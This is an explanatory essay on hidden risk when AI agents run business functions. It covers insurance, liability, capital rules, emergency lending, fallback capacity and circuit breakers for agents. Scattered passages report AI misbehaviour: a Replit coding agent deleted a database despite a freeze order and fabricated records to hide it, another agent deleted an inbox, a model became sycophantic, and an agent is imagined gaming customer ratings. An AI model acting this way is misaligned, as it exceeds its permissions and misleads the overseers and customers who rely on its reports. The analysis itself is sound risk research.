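If the bill was 100 before the change, dropping the backups cuts it to 96, but the premium brings the total to 102. The finance director would see in the first quarter that the change loses money, without waiting for a fire.

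This depends on the insurer knowing that the chance is 2%. If it believed the chance was 1%, it would charge 3%, and the bad policy would still look like a saving, with a total of 99. The premium outweighs the apparent saving only if the insurer puts the chance above 1.33%. To estimate the chance accurately, the insurer would need records of fires at similar suppliers and a current list of the firm's suppliers. It would also need to hear about changes, because insurers commonly set premiums for a year and the agent could drop a supplier the day after signing. Someone other than the agent must buy the cover, because the agent could easily cut costs by cancelling it.

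The insurer has hidden risk too. If it charged 3% for this cover, it would make a profit in 98 quarters out of 100 but lose money on average, much like LJM. Its premiums are informative only if somebody checks that it can pay its claims. Using premiums as a warning also assumes that insurers are willing to cover what AI agents do.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A contract on whether the factory will stop for lack of parts within a year should trade at about 7.8 cents, because a 2% chance of a stoppage each quarter gives a 1 − 0.98⁴ chance of at least one in four quarters. If traders learned that the agent had dropped the backups, the price could move within minutes, far faster than an insurance premium. But traders would have to find out first, and the people who know are mostly the firm's own staff and suppliers.

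Prices for rare events can also stay wrong for a long time. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within a year, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 4 cents. A trader who bets against the event puts up 96 cents and makes an average profit of 2 cents, a return of about 2.1%. If a safe bond pays 4% and the market pays no interest, the trader has no reason to correct the price. In such a small market, a manager could cheaply hold the price down by betting that nothing will go wrong. Worse, someone inside the firm could bet on a stoppage and then cause it.

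**Rewards for finding faults.** A firm can pay outsiders who report a weakness, as many software companies do for security flaws. Such a scheme measures how hard faults are to find, and it can produce results within days, before anyone has lost money. It could also bring in information the firm doesn't have. For example, if two suppliers buy the same chemical from one plant, a worker there could report it.

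When nobody claims a reward for finding a fault, the software may have no fault, or the reward may be too small to justify the search. A firm that wants to look safe can also make the most likely faults ineligible or dispute every claim, and someone who finds a valuable fault may secretly sell it to someone else instead of reporting it. If AI agents both write the software and hunt for the rewards, they could plant faults to find later. The number of rewards paid is therefore a poor measure of safety, but each genuine report still gives the firm a specific fault to fix.

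### Results that never fall due

Disputes about what a financial asset is worth usually end because somebody owes cash. An option expires on a known day, a bond matures, and a depositor can ask for their money at any time. Financial institutions can postpone the loss, as a bank does when it extends a bad loan, but they normally have to keep finding money to do so.

A proxy such as reported safety or customer satisfaction has no date on which the firm must deliver what the proxy stands for. A support agent might raise its average rating from 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 by asking for ratings only after conversations that went well. Nobody can demand that the firm make good on the score, so it could stay at 4.7 for years while customers grew less satisfied. In Christiano's story, reports similarly stay perfect to the end because AI systems control every means of checking them.

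When no fixed date forces hidden losses into view, a firm can sometimes set one itself. The manufacturer could refuse all deliveries from its main supplier for one week a year and see whether the factory keeps running. It could telephone 200 randomly chosen customers each spring, including those whom the agent never asked for a rating. For slower effects, such as whether an agent's financial advice leaves people better off after ten years, a firm could give the advice to a random half of those who want it and later compare the two groups. But managers who like their current figures can postpone such tests indefinitely, whereas a fund that has sold an option cannot postpone its expiry.

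## Bankruptcy, liability and emergency rescue

Managers can't postpone running out of cash the way they can postpone a test that might embarrass them. A company that can't pay its debts usually enters bankruptcy, a court process that stops the losses from growing and divides them among its creditors. Lenders with collateral are normally paid first and shareholders last. Bankruptcy also opens the company's books to outsiders and often removes a failed strategy from the market.

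A failed company's books can reveal a lot about the risks it hid. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, found that the bank had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet shortly before reporting dates. This made its debts look smaller, and Lehman had not told its investors.

### Winding up a firm that AI agents run

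A court could put a trustee in charge of an AI-run firm, like any other, and the trustee could quickly block the agents' access to the firm's bank accounts. Closing the firm in an orderly way would be harder. A trustee usually asks the staff which orders are urgent and which customers are likely to pay. If nobody on the staff knows, the trustee may have to keep the agents running and keep paying the company that supplies them.

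An AI agent has no assets of its own to divide among creditors. The actuary Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no country's law treats an agent as a person, so its owner is responsible for what it does. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe several ways the deployer or developer could face a claim under American law. If the agent counts as a product, the people it harms can sue any company in the supply chain. If its work counts as a service, the deployer may be liable for choosing the agent carelessly, supervising it badly or simply being in charge of it.

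If a fire stops the purchasing agent's factory, the customers have a simpler claim, because the manufacturer promised them goods and didn't deliver. Unless their contracts excuse fires, it hardly matters who chose the suppliers. But the customers can collect only what the manufacturer has.

The records of an AI-run firm could be better than Lehman's or much worse. A complete log would show every order, and investigators could rerun the model on the same inputs. But Li describes a case in which OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that a web page that misled an agent may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

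Failed strategies sometimes survive in finance too. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, nearly collapsed in 1998, and 14 banks put in about $3.6 billion so that it could wind down gradually. Its founder, John Meriwether, then opened a new fund with similar methods and closed it in 2009 after heavy losses. He had to find investors willing to overlook his history. But when an AI-run firm fails, copies of its agent may already be working elsewhere, and their deployers may never connect the failure with the agent, because a cause such as a fire at a supplier can look like bad luck.

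On the other hand, a developer can withdraw or retrain a faulty model everywhere at once, while a bankruptcy court can't withdraw a bad investment idea from every firm that uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it began restoring the earlier version three days later and took about a day to finish. Users had noticed the flattery almost immediately, but it would be much harder to spot that a model had become slightly more willing to drop backup suppliers. A developer also can't recall a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

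### When owners have too little to lose

Bankruptcy also affects decisions long before a firm fails. Under limited liability, a company's owners lose no more than they invested, so any larger loss falls on the people the company owes. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that the threat of paying damages deters people only up to the value of what they own. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, compares this to warning a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million, which may work no better than a warning about $10,000.

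The purchasing agent shows how the problem works. Dropping the backup suppliers saves 4% of the quarterly bill and creates a 2% chance of a stoppage that costs 300%. Suppose the manufacturer would owe the whole 300% to customers, suppliers and lenders, and its owners take out the savings each quarter. Measuring everything as a percentage of the bill, the owners' average result per quarter is:

4 − 0.02 × (capital or 300, whichever is smaller)

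| Capital | Owners' average loss from stoppages | Owners' average result | Average loss left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| 200 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 250 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 300 or more | 6 | −2 | 0 |

With capital equal to one quarter's bill, the owners gain 2 on average while everyone else loses 4. The policy still loses 2 overall, but a finance director who fully understands the risk would now have a reason to approve it. If capital is above 200, the owners do better to keep the backups.

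The break-even level of capital is the saving divided by the chance of disaster, which here is 4 / 0.02 = 200. If the chance is only 0.5% and a stoppage costs 1,200, the average loss is still 6, but the break-even level rises to 4 / 0.005 = 800. For the same average harm, a rarer disaster therefore takes more capital to deter, and rare disasters are also the most likely to be missing from a firm's record.

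If a stoppage would close the firm for good, its owners stand to lose its future profits as well as their capital. With capital of 100 and future profits worth 120 today, they would lose 220, which is enough to make the backups worth keeping. A long-established manufacturer may therefore be careful even with little capital, whereas a company set up last month to run a single agent has much less to lose.

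Owners can also split a business up. A deployer with ten plants and capital of 1,000 in one company would bear the full cost of one stoppage. If it put each plant in a separate company with capital of 100, it would lose only that 100, a third of the cost. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a taxi sued an owner who had spread his cabs across ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum legal insurance. New York's highest court held that dividing the business and keeping little capital in each company weren't enough to make the owner personally liable. AI agents could make this tactic cheaper by doing work that even a two-taxi company needs people for, such as driving and keeping accounts.

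### Capital, bonds and registration

The most direct remedy is to require more capital. Banks already face such rules, and a regulator could extend them to firms that let AI agents sign contracts or move money. But the right amount depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. A requirement of 200 would be enough for the original purchasing agent but far too little for the version with the rarer stoppage. A requirement set too high keeps out useful firms or drives them elsewhere. Pearson argues that if American banks had to meet an 80% capital requirement, much of their lending would move to less regulated companies.

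Pearson mainly considers "untethered" agents, which no one can trace to a responsible person or company. An agent's creator might have died, or might live in a country that ignores foreign courts. Pearson asks whether such agents would behave better if they had to hold money that a court could seize. This would require an agent to have a lasting identity, value money, and keep its money where the law can reach it. An agent that can copy itself under a new name may not have a lasting identity, and nobody knows how reliably future agents would value money. Even if the threat of losing money did influence agents, they might come to treat a fine as the price of doing harm.

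In a critical reply, Broughel observes that the burden would really fall on companies that deal with these agents, such as computing providers and payment processors, because they would be liable for serving an unregistered one.

Most business agents in 2026 still have a deployer, which makes the problem easier. The deployer can hold the capital, and the agent needn't care about money. If a stoppage would cost the deployer more than the agent saves, the deployer has a reason to look for hidden risk before using the agent in more plants.

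A court must first be able to find the deployer. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses schemes for registering and identifying autonomous agents. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level adds legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive to register. At the full level, the agent's sponsor must also post a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the sponsor doesn't meet its obligations.

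A surety normally recovers what it pays from whoever broke the promise, so it has good reason to check a firm's finances before issuing a bond. Outsiders could also learn something about the risk from the bond's price, as they could from insurance premiums. But offering limited liability as a reward could recreate the judgment-proof problem. If the bond covers 50 and the firm has 100, victims of the 300 stoppage would still go unpaid for at least half their loss. Werbach would let courts set limited liability aside in some cases, which is known as piercing the corporate veil. The injured man in New York sought much the same remedy without success.

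A proposal for Delaware, where many American companies register, would give AI-run companies limited liability only inside a supervised trial and only while they followed its rules (Fortune, 2026). They would have to hold capital in proportion to their liability, and the state could shut a system down. That power may matter more than the capital requirement, since an early shutdown can prevent a loss that the capital wouldn't cover.

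### Compulsory insurance and mutual pools

Compulsory insurance is another way around the shortage of capital. Few drivers could pay for a serious crash, so most countries make them buy cover from an insurer that can. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for some harms.

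For the purchasing agent, the result depends on what the insurer can see:

- If the insurer checks the supplier list, it charges nothing extra for a firm with backups and 6 for a firm without them. Dropping the backups saves 4 and costs 6, so the firm keeps them however little capital it has.
- If the insurer can't check, it has to charge both firms the same. Dropping the backups now saves 4 and costs the firm nothing.

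In the second case, insurance makes matters worse. A firm with capital of 250 would have kept its backups without insurance, but full cover gives it a reason to drop them. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. The insurer could make the firm pay the first 200 or more of any claim, but that works only if the firm has 200, so capital requirements would still be needed.

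Insurance also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the companies are liable for them. A firm that would never have to pay has little reason to buy cover. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave victims worse off if the gain in safety is small. Many potential victims already have insurance, so making companies insure the same harms again would raise total costs.

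Firms that ordinary insurers turn away can insure one another. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes pools for finance, healthcare and human resources, modelled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs that shipowners began forming in 1855. Afroze notes that these clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Members of a pool pay for each other's carelessness, so they have a reason to inspect one another. They also understand the business better than an outsider would.

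Pooling works less well if many members depend on one model or supplier. Suppose 100 manufacturers each have the purchasing agent's 2% risk and pay 6 a quarter into a pool, for a total of 600. If stoppages are independent, about two members claim each quarter and the pool roughly breaks even. If a single fire would stop all 100, the pool pays nothing in most quarters but owes 30,000 after a fire, equal to 50 quarters of contributions. After three years without a fire it would have saved 7,200, or 24% of what it needed, and members might have reduced their contributions because there had been no claims.

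America's nuclear industry insures against accidents in layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry together covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory state insurance for AI disasters that could bankrupt any developer, with fees based on experts' estimates of each developer's risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

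Catastrophe bonds can raise money outside the insurance industry, but the investors who buy them are selling crash insurance, much as LJM did. They need a good estimate of the risk to know whether the interest is high enough. Trout and colleagues similarly object that the developers know far more about the risk than the investors would.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers already bear much of the risk from AI agents, often without having meant to. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that don't mention AI. These policies cover risks such as cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability. The report's contributors include people at the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells cover for AI agents and so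 benefits if firms think their existing policies are inadequate.

Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. Since January 2026, they have been able to add a standard clause excluding generative AI to American general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed their own versions. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. A few specialists sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much cover.

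Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position on a threat, they covered it in 52.7% of cases, excluded it in 19.7% and left it ambiguous in the rest. Several companies cover hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against models becoming less accurate over time. Leung and colleagues relied largely on public descriptions, including marketing, so they caution that the actual contracts probably cover less.

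They found no public product that covers losses when one model's failure harms many insurers' customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's developer, because three developers supply over 80% of the business market. The exclusion protects insurers from the correlated failure that would bankrupt a mutual pool, but leaves their customers without cover for it.

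The factory stoppage involving the purchasing agent would be hard to classify. Some business policies pay when a fire at a supplier halts production, and the fire has nothing to do with AI. But an insurer whose policy excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI might argue that the factory stopped only because an agent had cancelled the backup suppliers. Leung and colleagues expect disputes over whether AI caused a loss or was just part of the background. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, suggests it is more useful to ask, before selling a policy, what the agent has authority to do. An agent that recommends suppliers is a smaller risk than one that can cancel them.

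AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance too. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) cites a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't get as much as it might need for potential lawsuits, and that some AI companies had considered setting aside investors' money instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because many American businesses can't in practice undertake an activity without insurance for it.

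Insurers can also do harm by withdrawing cover suddenly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks had made insurance a condition of their loans, so construction projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear that a large AI disaster could similarly halt firms whose own agents had done nothing wrong.

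### Lending in a panic

In a financial panic, a central bank can act as a lender of last resort by lending to firms that are sound but short of cash. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, set out the classic rule in *Lombard Street* (1873). The central bank should lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. The collateral protects the central bank and excludes firms that have nothing of value to pledge, while the high rate discourages firms that could borrow elsewhere.

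Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has made loans on which borrowers will repay $110 million over the next few years. If every depositor wants cash today, the bank must sell the loans immediately, perhaps for $85 million, and it fails. If the central bank instead lends it $100 million against the loans, the bank can pay its depositors now and repay the central bank as the borrowers repay their loans. Depositors who know this will happen have less reason to run.

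The Federal Reserve did something similar in March 2023. Two days after regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, it announced a programme that lent to banks for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities. The Federal Reserve valued these securities at face value, so a bond that would have sold for $81 could secure a loan of $100. In the first few days, banks borrowed about $12 billion this way and owed about $153 billion under the Federal Reserve's regular emergency lending. Outstanding loans under the new programme peaked at about $168 billion in January 2024, and it stopped making loans that March.

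The programme's terms were more generous than Bagehot recommended. Its interest rate was also low, and by late 2023 banks could profit by borrowing from it and depositing the money at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve raised the programme's rate in January 2024 to stop this.

Emergency lending works because the shortage is of money, and a central bank can create as much money as it needs. It has no comparable power to supply what firms would lack after a general failure of AI agents.

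### What would run short

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 gives some idea of the difficulty. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't download the fix, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines told investors that it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta had enough money, but it was short of working computers and of people to restart the crashed ones.

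Firms would also need records they could trust. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent at Replit, a software company, that deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the damage. A firm can restore a deleted database from a backup, but false records are harder to fix if nobody knows when they began. If an agent started misreporting inventory in March and the firm found out in September, every backup since March would contain the errors, and someone would have to count what was in the warehouse.

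Money would still help a firm pay wages while it recovered. But if 100 manufacturers all needed parts from the same surviving supplier, emergency loans would let them bid up the price without increasing the supply of parts.

The nearest counterpart to a central bank's money is fallback capacity, meaning people, older systems and inventory that can take over when the AI systems stop. Firms have to build it in advance. Suppose the manufacturer can keep a small team able to do its purchasing by hand, at a cost of 0.5% of the quarterly purchasing bill, and the team would prevent a stoppage costing 300% of that bill. The team is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 0.5 / 300, or about 0.17% a quarter, which is once in 150 years. But owners whose capital equals only 100% of the bill can lose no more than that, so the team is worth paying for to them only if the chance is above 0.5%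 a quarter, or once in 50 years. Owners with little to lose therefore have too little reason to pay for fallback capacity, and an agent that they judge by the purchasing bill would have an incentive to cut the team.

### How long people keep their skills

A fallback team is useful only if it can still do the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

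A loss of six percentage points in three months would be alarming, but AI may not explain all of it. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI. The doctors also did 1,382 examinations in total in the later period, up from 795, so they may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found on their own before, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed. A trial that assigned clinics to AI at random and regularly tested the doctors without it would give a clearer answer.

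Research on pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and physical control of the aircraft were a little rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed.

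If purchasing is similar, a former buyer might still remember how to place an order but no longer know which suppliers were reliable or which prices were suspicious. The manufacturer could slow this decline by having its team do all the purchasing for one week each quarter, which would also show whether the old ordering system still worked. The firm would also need to keep hiring, because practice can't preserve the skills of people who have retired, and someone who has only ever approved an agent's orders has no earlier skill to recover.

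### The danger of expecting a rescue

The main argument against rescuing firms is moral hazard. The manufacturer with capital of 250 keeps its backup suppliers because dropping them would cost its owners 5 on average and save only 4. If the owners expect the government to protect their investment in half of all stoppages, their average loss falls to 2.5, and they do better to drop the backups. Expecting a rescue therefore makes a stoppage more likely, even before the government spends anything.

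Lenders charge a bank less if they think the government will rescue it. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2014) estimated that this subsidy was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The subsidy also rewards banks for growing large enough that lenders expect a rescue.

A rescue can protect some people and not others. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities protected every depositor but let the shareholders lose their investment. Bank owners therefore still have a reason to be careful, although large depositors now have less reason to choose a careful bank. Refusing all support would preserve everyone's incentive to be careful, but a panic could then destroy sound firms too.

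Trout and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, because governments can't credibly promise not to intervene after a disaster. For an AI supplier, the most valuable support might be permission to keep a faulty model running, rather than money. Suppose a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all use. Switching it off would cause immediate, visible harm, while leaving it on would create only a chance of something worse. The regulator has much the same reason to wait as a bank that gives a struggling borrower more time to repay. A supplier that expects the regulator to wait has less reason to find such faults early and more reason to become hard to replace.

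There is little direct evidence that AI suppliers think this way, but withdrawing a model can be difficult even when far less is at stake. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched a successor, but restored it for paying users within days after many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, by which time, it said, 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. A hospital that has built its records system around a model would find it harder to switch than people who chat with one.

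Fallback capacity reduces this kind of moral hazard, whereas emergency lending tends to increase it. If hospitals can work without the model for a month, a regulator can switch it off without shutting them down, and its supplier can't count on being indispensable. A regulator could therefore require essential services to show, in regular drills, that they can run for a set time without their main AI supplier.

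## Whether faster and more capable optimizers make the problem worse

A hospital can fall back on its older systems only after someone notices a fault and switches the AI off. Until then the fault keeps doing damage. If the damage builds up at a steady rate:

loss before anyone intervenes = rate of loss × reaction time

An agent that works faster can cause losses faster. A more capable agent might also find harmful strategies that a weaker one would miss, but that claim needs its own evidence.

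### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new order software in time for 1 August 2012. The SEC later found that a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still held a program Knight no longer used. When the market opened at 9:30, the old program started sending orders without tracking which had already been filled. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

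At that rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The rate is only an average, since part of the loss came when Knight got rid of the shares. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alarms, so the delay wasn't all due to a lack of warning. Then, while looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same error on those servers.

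Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the trading. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second, so an automatic stop would have helped far more than a quicker team.

The formula works less well for hidden risk. A factory stoppage happens all at once, and switching off the purchasing agent after the fire doesn't bring back the backup suppliers. How long the risk goes unnoticed matters more. If an agent overpays by $10,000 a minute and its employer stops it after five minutes, the loss is $50,000. If it overpays by $1,000 a day and nobody notices for a year, the loss is $365,000. Still, speed can make hidden risk harder to catch. A human buyer might take months to end 200 backup contracts, and a colleague might object along the way, but an agent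 could end them all in an afternoon.

### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later trade. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the company's computer program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

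At 2:45 that afternoon, an automatic rule paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause, and some briefly sold for a cent. American prosecutors later said that a British trader's fake orders had contributed to the crash, so the selling program may not have been the only cause.

Exchanges soon added pauses for individual shares. Under current rules, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at a limit set around its recent average. Halts for the whole market date back to the crash of 1987. All trading in American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

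A halt can also make people rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when a main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On the fourth trading day, the index hit both limits within half an hour of opening. The authorities dropped the rule that evening.

### Crises that could unfold in minutes

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In their account, banks and funds already try to make a profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day they try to survive, and they must choose between selling and staying put. An AI that judges a shock to be small will stay or even buy, which supports prices. If it judges the shock to be dangerous, it will sell at once, because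 the first to sell gets the best price.

Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make markets calmer on most days and extreme losses more severe. That would resemble LJM's record on a larger scale, since years of calm would make AI traders look safe. They argue for both effects but measure neither. They acknowledge that AI hadn't yet caused a notable crisis and rely on older trading programs for comparison.

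AI could also act too fast for people to stop a panic informally, as the banker J. P. Morgan did in 1907 when he persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a crisis. An AI might sell a bank's holdings before its owner could answer a call from the head of the Federal Reserve. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks announce in advance that they will step in automatically if prices fall by a set amount. If the promise is believable, an AI has no reason to bet on a larger fall, and the central bank may never have to act. But a badly designed promise would encourage firms to take more risk at the public's expense.

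Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised a similar worry about bank deposits on 16 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). He said that an AI agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move a customer's money immediately, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could act. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that his warning covered legitimate agents acting on their customers' instructions.

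The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows how little time banks already have to respond. Customers asked for $42 billion in one day, or about $70 million a minute over ten hours, and the bank couldn't move enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow what it needed. If AI agents had made the same requests in half an hour, the rate would have been $1.4 billion a minute. Payment systems might not have handled the transfers that quickly, but other depositors would still have learned from the unpaid requests that the bank was in trouble.

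It is less certain that agents would all leave together, since simulated depositors ran in one study and split in another. Barr was also describing a possibility, though he reported that large banks were already seeing agents try to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not confirm that the customers had agreed. According to Infobae, he named no banks and gave no figures. He wanted banks to verify consent for each action and set technical limits on what agents can do. A limit on how much money an agent can move in an hour would slow a run even if the agents were acting properly.

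### Pausing agents outside an exchange

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending circuit breakers, the automatic trading halts used on exchanges, to AI agents. The paper considers a future network of agents that together can do things none of them can do alone. These agents would operate in controlled markets with several layers of protection, including the circuit breakers. The markets would be cut off from the open internet and from real financial systems, and people would check the agents' outputs before they had any effect outside.

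This separation would create a point where activity could be halted. An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through it, but purchasing agents that email suppliers and sign contracts have no such central point. An agent's deployer can switch it off, its developer can suspend the model for every customer, and a bank can block its payments, but each of them sees only part of what is happening. The deployer knows its own orders but not whether 50 other firms' agents are cancelling contracts with the same supplier. The developer might see that, but only by closely monitoring its customers' business.

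Someone must also decide what should trigger a halt. Exchanges use prices, which everyone can see. A purchasing department could stop further cancellations once, say, 10% of parts had only one supplier. This would be better than a limit on sudden bursts of activity, such as more than five cancelled contracts in a day, which would catch an agent that suddenly went wrong but miss one that dropped a backup supplier every week, or 52 in a year. Knight also needed a limit on how much risk had built up, not just on the speed of activity.

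Shareholders usually lose little when an exchange halts trading for 15 minutes, but a factory that stops buying parts will eventually stop production. Suppose each halt costs the manufacturer $20,000 in staff time and urgent orders, and the rule sets off one false alarm a month. False alarms then cost $240,000 a year. If the halt would prevent a runaway error that has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 million, it saves $200,000 a year on average and isn't worth having. If a looser rule sets off only one false alarm a quarter, the yearly cost falls to $80,000 and the halt is worthwhile, provided that the rule still catches the error.

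Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that switching off a single important AI system would work in most financial crises. A market-wide halt stops everyone at once, whereas switching off one system could leave its trades half finished and force the others to react. A business could face similar trouble if it stopped an agent that had cancelled one supplier but not yet signed with another, since the factory could be left with neither. A safer halt would block new commitments, let the agent finish those already under way, and hand urgent orders to a person.

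### Searching for gaps in the rules

Rules leave things out, just as a purchasing bill does, and a more capable agent may find gaps that a weaker one would miss. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019) gives the example of EURISKO, a program that entered a fleet war game in 1981. It beat every human player, partly by sinking its own slowest ships so the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre faster. A human commander would have known this was unacceptable, but no rule prohibited it. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and EURISKO found new gaps and won again.

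A predictable regulator makes this kind of search easier. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann point out that a company might wait days for an answer from a human official but could question an AI regulator every few seconds. At two days per answer, the company can ask about 180 questions a year, while at one second per answer it can ask 86,400 a day and map exactly where the rules stop. Human officials are also harder to exploit because they are a little unpredictable. A regulator can't easily make its AI unpredictable too, because people expect the law to treat similar cases alike.

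A more capable optimizer doesn't always behave worse, since it can also find better honest strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer could cut its purchasing bill by 5% through good bargaining and by another 4% through giving up protection. A weak agent might find honest savings of 2% and stop. A stronger one might find all 5%, and the firm would be better off. The danger comes if the firm still rewards further cuts after that, because the only savings left come from giving up protection.

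### A trading program that learned to push prices

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a program could find a gap of this kind in a simulated market. Each purchase raised the share price and each sale lowered it, but large trades moved the price only slightly more than small ones:

price change = θ × (size of trade)^0.1

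Here θ is a small constant. Selling 20 shares at once lowers the price only about 1.35 times (20^0.1) as much as selling one. A trader can therefore push the price up by buying in many small steps, then sell everything at once near the top. Each trade also had a cost that grew with its size, so the strategy was profitable only on a small scale.

The program had 21 steps in each round and had to finish with no shares. It was given the time, the price and the number of shares it held, but not the formula. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one.

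The researchers compared it with a conventional method that started with the form of the formula but had to estimate its numbers from simulated trades. They tested the strategies on 1,000 new rounds at three levels of volatility (the size of random price movements). The table shows the average result per round in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money.

| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
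|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program, 500 practice rounds | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Conventional method, 500 simulated orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Conventional method, 5,000 simulated orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

The learning program made a small but statistically reliable profit at the two lower volatility levels. The conventional method lost heavily when it had only 500 orders to learn from, because errors in its estimates led it to the wrong strategy. With 5,000 orders and the lowest volatility, the conventional method earned more than the learning program.

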